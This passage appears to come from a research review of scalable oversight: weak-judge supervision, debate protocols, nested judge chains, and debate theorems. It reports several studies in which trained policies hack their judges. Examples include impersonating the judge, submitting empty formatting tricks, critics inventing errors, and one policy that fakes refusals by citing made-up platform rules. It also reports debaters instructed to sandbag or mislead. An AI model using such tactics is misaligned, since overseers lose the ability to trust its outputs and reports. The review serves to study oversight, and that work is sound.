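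Michael also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because judges score higher on it when they divide their verdicts evenly, and a consultant makes a judge more inclined to approve. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by approving half of them, but about 0.40 by approving nine in ten. In reply, the authors calculated the scores of random judges that approved solutions as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the difference in approval rates accounted for about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. This seems to answer the objection to the measure, but the objection to the set-up still stands.

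### Criticism from a weaker model

A model too weak to judge might still be useful as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. The weak model only had to point the stronger one in a useful direction, for instance by suggesting that it check a boundary case. It did not have to solve the problem or give a verdict.

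On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% alone and 75.0%, or two more problems, after receiving comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% itself. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test after receiving comments from a version about a quarter of its size. On graduate-level science questions, it gained only 1.5 percentage points.

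It is unclear how much of this came from the comments, because the study did not test the strong model revising its answer without them. On the instruction-following test, the researchers also deliberately chose comments that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Phi-4 still scored 68.3%, compared with 61.6% without revising. A second attempt may therefore have helped regardless of what the critic wrote.

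Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the helpful comments, which they selected partly by checking whether the revised answer was correct. That check requires the ground truth, which a developer would not have for the problems where weak supervision is most needed. Criticising may well be easier than judging, but the developer would still need a way to decide which criticisms to trust.

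### When the judged model's errors become harder to see

The gap between the two models has its own effect, and this is clearest when the judge works alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to several thousand problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured separately how often a judge accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

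Judges accepted most right answers, whichever model had written them, but they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the judged model was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

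A better judge did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was used to filter out strong models' wrong maths answers, the share of right answers rose by at most about 10 percentage points. Strong models make fewer errors, which limits the possible gain, but both judges were also worse at finding these errors than those of weaker models.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the value of a more capable judge depends on how hard the problem is. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were steadily better at judging solutions. On hard maths problems, the improvement levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. One reason for the plateau is that judges often work out their own answer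 and compare it with the one they are judging. When judges rejected a right answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time.

Even a judge stronger than the judged model can be unreliable. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) asked GPT-5 to assess 48 proofs by the weaker model GPT-OSS, for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were flawed, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Showing it a correct solution did not fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

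An error rate of that size is most damaging when good work is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs are sound, and a judge accepts all of those along with 15% of the flawed ones. It will accept about 19 proofs, 14 of them flawed. The same would apply to a judge looking for the few important results among the many an automated researcher produces.

### Similar models make worse judges of each other

Models can differ in developer and family as well as in capability. Elasky and colleagues always took the judge and the debaters from the same developer, and often from the same model family. Such models may share blind spots, but a reader of the post pointed out that they might also understand each other's arguments better.

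Results from judges working alone point to shared blind spots. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a model's accuracy rose when only the solutions a judge accepted were counted. The improvement was largest when the judge and the judged model came from different families and smallest when a model judged itself. Better problem solvers were more likely to approve wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong ones from other families.

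Shared blind spots complicate the evidence on the gap. The two models in the Qwen2.5-72B example differ in family as well as strength, since one is a Llama and the other a newer Qwen, so shared blind spots may account for part of the fall from 68% to 17%. Similarly, *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that language-model judges became worse at detecting deception as the judged agent grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but all the models in that test were from the Qwen2.5 family. In the same test, a 7-billion-parameter judge did much better on the largest agents when it used formal verification, which suggests that a good tool can sometimes make up for a lack of capability.

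On some tasks, a checker from a different model family can also make up for being less capable. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model can detect another's errors. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, stronger checkers did better. A checker that lacks a fact cannot notice when another model gets it wrong, even if the two were trained differently.

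### Measuring the gap as a contest

None of these studies says how often a judge will succeed at a given distance from the judged model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by treating supervision as a game. The judge wins if supervision succeeds, and the judged model wins if it fails. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict the result from the difference between the two players:

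P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − J)/400))

*J* is the judge's rating in the game and *M* is the judged model's. If the ratings are equal, the judge wins half the time. If the judge is 400 points behind, it wins about 9.1% of the time.

A model's skill at such a game is not the same as its general ability. To measure the latter, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They proposed that the two are related by a curve with three parts:

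- **Floor:** below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference.
- **Slope:** above that level, skill rises in a straight line as general ability increases.
- **Plateau:** beyond a second level, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so further ability adds nothing.

All three parts showed up in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The steepness of the slope varies between games and can differ between the two roles in the same game.

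The researchers applied the method to debate and to three other games, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In debate, judges improved as their general ability increased, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. This result is more hopeful than the one for judges working alone. When both debaters become stronger, their improvements should largely cancel out, because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. However, the main debate result rests on only 20 questions about common misconceptions, and on one of the three other question sets, judges barely improved with general ability.

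For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates assume the best possible number of intermediate judges, an arrangement explained below. The debate figure is less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. It is not directly comparable with the other figures, because a player who acts at random almost never wins those games.

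A gap of 400 points is also larger than any the study tested. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was rated 1103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, was rated 1377. The estimates extend straight lines from this 274-point range, so a floor or plateau just outside it would change them. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post on the same work, adds that success falls quickly towards zero beyond about 1,000 points. This can only apply to the three games other than debate, because guessing keeps the success rate in debate near 50%.

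### Chains of judges

If one judge cannot bridge a large gap, several judges might bridge it in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of AI helps align the next.

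Shorter steps make each judge more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that the chain covers a total gap of *G* points in *n* equal steps, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Let *A* be the judge's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which its rating would exceed that of a judged model with the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then:

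P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

The expression in square brackets is the chance of success at one step. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage | Each step, 400-point advantage | Whole chain, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
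| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Without an advantage for the judge, dividing the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. With two steps, each judge is only 200 points behind and succeeds 24.0% of the time, but the chance that both succeed is 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%. Using more, smaller steps doesn't help, because even a judge as strong as the model it faces wins only half the time, and the chance that every step succeeds keeps falling as steps are added.

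With a 400-point advantage, a single judge is level with the judged model and succeeds half the time. If two judges split the gap into two steps, each is effectively 200 points ahead, and their higher success rate more than makes up for needing both to succeed. Using more than two steps lowers the overall chance of success. A judge with this advantage would beat a model of its own strength 90.9% of the time, so no step can exceed that rate, however small it is. Going from two steps to four raises each step's success rate from 76.0% to 84.9%, which is too little to compensate for the two additional chances to fail.

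For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time over the same gap, two judges would each need a built-in advantage of about 700 points. Keeping each increase in capability small is therefore not enough to make the plan safe, because the supervision method must also strongly favour the judge. Developers could test this before building a chain by measuring how often a judge succeeds against a model of its own strength. In this mathematical model, no step can have a higher success rate than that.

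If judges improve more with general ability than the models they supervise, later steps in a chain become easier and longer chains are more useful. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the judged model improved more, so the judge's initial advantage would disappear as both became more capable.

The calculation also assumes that success at one step produces a fully trustworthy judge for the next, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Real errors might not be independent. If one blind spot causes most failures, successes will tend to occur together, and the whole chain will succeed more often than the formula predicts. But if each model passes on a small flaw that its judge rated harmless, the flaws could add up, and the chain could end with an unsafe model even though every judge appeared to succeed.

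## What happens when a stronger model is trained to satisfy the judge?

The judges described so far mostly assessed answers from models that had never trained against them. Training against a judge changes the answers it assesses. Suppose a judge is right about 97% of ordinary answers but approves any solution that ends with a certain phrase. If the model almost never writes the phrase, the flaw will hardly affect the judge's measured accuracy. But once the model happens to write it and is rewarded, training makes the phrase more common, which brings more rewards. The same judge is then assessing mostly the kind of answer it gets wrong.

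### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The judges had an easy task because they saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. The six judges the researchers measured had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's ordinary answers, but several often accepted a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as correct.

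Higher accuracy did not make a judge safer. A judge fine-tuned to verify answers had an accuracy of 0.979 but accepted the brace on 63% of problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had an accuracy of 0.933 and accepted the brace on 13%. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

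exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and works 63% of the time earns about six rewards per step. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first trick to take over always had the highest exposure, but it was the trick the judge accepted most readily in only six of them. Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough, because the danger also depends on what the policy tends to write.

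The researchers had to teach the policy these tricks by fine-tuning it on examples. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without this fine-tuning it never exploited a judge within 300 training steps. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about which flaw a policy will find than about how often policies find one unaided.

It also found exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. When nearly all honest attempts fail, one accepted trick stands out, and it affected training about 2.6 times as strongly as the same trick did on easy problems. This is bad news for using a judge on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where extra supervision would be most useful.

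### More convincing, but no more correct

Training can find flaws much subtler than a stray brace. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B write several answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and judge them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to exploit.

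On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, training did not inflate the judge's pass rate, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The problem was therefore the judge's rewards, not the training algorithm.

This judge was poor to begin with, since it accepted 65% of wrong answers before training. Training raised that to 91%. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average and were neatly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

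| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges from different families to agree helped, but it still let through more than half of the wrong answers. Requiring agreement protects against errors that the judges make independently, but training a policy to win their agreement favors wrong answers that exploit the errors they share. When Zhou used the three judges' agreement as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

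In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern when the judge was a separate model, usually larger than the policy. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

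A judge can therefore be vulnerable even when it is not weaker than the policy. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end, and within each model family the larger judge did better. But with only 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and policy. The policies also had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The larger one gained 5.4 points when trained on the correct answers, so its failure to improve under a judge was due to the judge. The smaller one did not clearly improve even with the correct answers.

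### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution for itself still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The figure fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. The judge could already solve the problems, but without this step the proposed answer swayed it.

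Zhou also trained a policy with a stricter judge, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted that answer only if the two answers matched. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the change prevented judge hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The method works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This gives a limit:

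share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those problems the judge solves

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. If a judge solved only 20%, the limit would be 80%, which is almost no protection. The actual rate might be much lower because there are many ways to be wrong, but models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

Such a judge would also reject most of the policy's correct answers, because it can confirm an answer only if it has reached the same answer itself. A policy would get no reward for solving problems that its judge cannot solve, which is what a developer wants from a stronger model. In Zhou's experiment, the judge was in effect stronger than the policy, since it solved 93% of the problems on its own, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20%.

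Zhou took 16 programs for each of a set of programming problems, selected those the judge approved, and compared the judge's pass rate with the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge answer the problem itself before judging narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a less capable judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answering first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

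The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly. It is useful when the judge could find the answer itself but would otherwise accept a plausible mistake. It helps little with a research report, which has no single answer to match, or with a result the judge could not find itself.

### Training with an opponent

Debate is meant to work even when the judge cannot solve the problem, because the critic does part of the checking. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, and training a consultant produced no comparable gain. As in other hidden-story experiments, though,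 the judge lacked information rather than ability.

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed that advantage. The judge could read everything the debaters could, apart from their private reasoning. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, receives a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, now in the role of critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
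3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. The training algorithm updates the policy in both roles, but the judge stays frozen.

The researchers compared this with training against the judge alone, without a critic, and with training on the correct answers. For the debaters, they used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to give rewards. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

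The researchers tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to see whether the policy was hacking the judge. The MCC measures how well the judge's verdicts agree with the truth, using the counts of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

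A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If, after the policy has had some training, the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.29. The policy's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, although its answers are no more accurate. The judge's accuracy falls less sharply than its MCC, from 84% to 74%.

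Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

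Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward, which gives a PGR of about 0.45. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only three runs without debate, four with debate and one with the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

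Debate's stability matters more than its two-point gain. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who had one would train on it directly. Without one, rising rewards look like progress, and the developer may keep training long after accuracy has started to fall. Stopping late reduces accuracy much less with debate. Comparing peaks therefore favors the lone judge, because it assumes that training stops at the best moment.

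### Weaker judges and dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. Training against the weakened judge with a reply produced a policy almost as accurate as training against the normal judge without a reply. Replies made no difference with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same in experiments without training. Replies may therefore be worth adding only when a judge is too weak to check the critique itself.

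In debates before the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the proposer's first solution, the only part that a developer would keep, became more accurate.

The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose, and in some runs told the critic to mislead the judge. This matters because the theoretical case for debate assumes that both players try to win. Training overrode the proposer's instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The misleading critic kept inventing errors, but the proposer improved anyway. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction is a mild test. Training might not remove a model's hidden objective as easily, or the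 model might behave well only during training.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards lengthy arguments. Its texts grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, because a proposer that loses whatever it writes gets no information about which of its solutions are right.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, models trained through debate will hack the judge by default. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack. A limit reduces that advantage, but it also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Some mathematical mistakes can be explained in 150 words, but a flaw in a long experiment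 may need more because it can depend on how several pieces of code interact.

Another test suggests that the judge is a bottleneck. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right, and did so well, when the researchers trained it using the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. Either way, a critic that can tell whether a solution is right does not automatically learn to convey this to a weaker judge.

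### When critics learn to object to everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training made the proposer more accurate but the judge's verdicts less reliable. The debaters, a proposer and a critic, were copies of Qwen3-30B, and one of the judges was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With this weaker judge, the proposer did better than a model trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

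The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on differences between rewards, not on their absolute level. If the judge approves 40% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, it rejects most good work, but a right solution still receives twice as much reward on average. The direction of the errors matters too. A lone judge that has been hacked rewards bad answers, whereas a judge influenced by a harsh critic mainly withholds reward from good ones. Training can tolerate that fault, but a judge deciding whether to accept finished research would reject most of the good work.

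Several differences could explain why the judge held up better in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Their critic had a strict word limit, and their problems were harder for the policy. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so they had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win more easily by learning to invent them. Wells and colleagues also ran each protocol only once for their main results. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

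### Is it worth training the critic?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper way to imitate training, without changing the model. It collected 50 solutions to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it submitted whichever of several solutions the judge scored highest. Drawing more solutions imitates stronger training. The critic could likewise use whichever of several critiques most lowered the judge's score.

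On programming questions, choosing the solution that the lone judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique added almost nothing. A reply from the proposer helped on programming questions and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

A follow-up analysis attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging the judge's scores across them, and little to picking the harshest one. Averaging gives a better estimate of whether the solution is right because the judge's score after a single critique is noisy. If this holds up in real training, a developer could use several ordinary critiques instead of training a critic that might hack the judge.

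Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest the opposite. When the critic was not trained, debate did no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One likely reason for the disagreement is that choosing among existing answers puts much less pressure on the proposer than training does. The proposer cannot learn a new trick through selection that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may be good enough until it does. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and its estimates became too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. Its debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false errors before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

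### Judges that reason before they score

Another approach is to let the judge think for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests such as writing an essay. These requests have no answer key, so the researchers used scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, instead. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores on a large set of answers. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a policy, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policy's answers.

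Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked it, reaching almost the maximum score from that judge while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. The policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, which looked like a success.

One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, used an elaborate deception in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. When asked for an essay about good habits, for example, it refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade such writing. It then added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, praised the refusal as appropriate, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model gpt-oss-120b was still fooled after being warned about this pattern.

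The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policies based on two other models did not do as well, so training with a reasoning judge does not always produce such effective deception. But this case shows that a policy can learn to fool judges much stronger than itself, and that a high score from a second judge is weak evidence of quality.

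The usual tests of a judge did not predict how policies trained with it would behave. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, yet the policies they trained behaved very differently. The reasoning judges had this effect only when they learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They may have passed on its particular weaknesses along with its standards, which would help explain why the policies learned to exploit those weaknesses.

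### From mathematics to open-ended research

Failures on mathematics problems probably carry over to research more readily than successes do. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a judge can often check the steps. If a policy can hack a judge here, there is little reason to expect it to be safer when assessing whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion. In research, a persuasive argument is also harder to tell from a sound one, and the critic may have no decisive error to point to. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns against assuming that its results on code and logic puzzles apply to fuzzier tasks.

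In one respect, mathematics may make debate look worse than it would in research. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only the final answer. If the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right, which could mean solving the problem itself. A research report that depends on a faulty experiment has failed even if its conclusion is true, so exposing the fault might be enough to reject the report. Judging only the final answer also rewarded right answers reached by bad reasoning, so the experiment does not show that debate teaches a model to reason well.

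When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the policy's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas each problem needs different mathematics. If a policy is trained on a mixture of research tasks, a trick it learns on a few poorly judged ones could therefore spread to many others.

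It would also be harder to notice. Every result on debate training described here depends on an answer key, which showed when rewards and accuracy had diverged. For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the key with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training, but the policy that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would have passed that check.

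## What do the mathematical results guarantee?

A proof covers every question that meets its assumptions, including questions nobody can answer yet, which an experiment with an answer key can't test. Several theorems give conditions under which an honest debater wins. Their value for automated research depends on whether real models and judges can meet those conditions.

### How a judge can settle a large question by checking one item

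Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses a similar example to show how two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, can help.

The correct count is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026. She must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and she gives 43,391 for the lower half and 38,635 for the upper. The judge confirms that these add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob has counted the primes himself and knows that the lower half contains 43,390, so he challenges Alice's figure for that half. Alice must now split the lower half in two, Bob challenges one of the parts, and so on.

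Each round halves the range in dispute. After 20 rounds a single number is left, say 91, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. The judge only has to check 20 sums and test one number. A debate over a range of about a billion numbers would need only ten more rounds.

### The 2018 theorem

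Irving, Christiano and Amodei generalised this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If *H* is the program's verdict, *q* the question, and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on the debaters' statements, Alice can force a win when:

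there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes

In words, Alice has an opening statement that works whatever Bob replies, because she always has a good answer to his reply. Each extra statement lets the same judge settle harder problems:

| What the judge sees | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P: problems the judge can solve |
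| One proposed solution | NP: problems whose solutions the judge can check |
| A solution and one reply | Σ₂P: one level further up the same hierarchy |
| A polynomial number of statements | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular person or language model is such a judge.

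The result assumes that the debaters play optimally, that the question breaks down into parts the judge can put back together, and that the judge is right about the last part. Irving and colleagues doubted all three in practice. They called the hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest "far from a solid argument". They also feared that training could go in circles, because once both debaters became honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and one could then win by lying again. Counts are easy to break down because the judge only has to add them, but there may be no simple rule for combining several lines of evidence. People may also reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite.

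### Debaters with limited computing power

In the example, Bob could count the primes himself. But if the range included every number up to 1,000 bits long, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, an honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem requires, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however much computation the problem takes. For example, a person could give feedback on a whole legal contract, however long, after reading a small, fixed number of sentences. The results also cover human judgements that vary randomly.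 *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols with only one model arguing, which would remove the risk of two debaters colluding.

A drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. Suppose two models disagree about a large change to a program. In a debate that narrows round by round, they might end up disagreeing only about which version of a library the system uses, which a person could look up. Under doubly-efficient debate, the model that wrote the code would first have to document how and why every piece of it works.

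### Flaws that neither debater can find

Narrowing the dispute round by round avoids this work, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims it is prime anyway. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

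Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. RSA encryption relies on this being hard. He can only guess, so the debate will probably end at an interval that contains no factor, and Alice will win. She doesn't know where the flaw is either. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but an argument about evidence may have no such test. The judge also can't trust Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

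In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last step, a human judgement shows how far off Bob was.

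Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and her conclusion holds only if all of them are true. Both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim a probability of 90%. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't locate herself.

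Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with computing power comparable to Alice's, but only if she divides each claim into a few subclaims. Their bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, so with ten subclaims the factor is already about a billion.

### Why an honest argument must be stable

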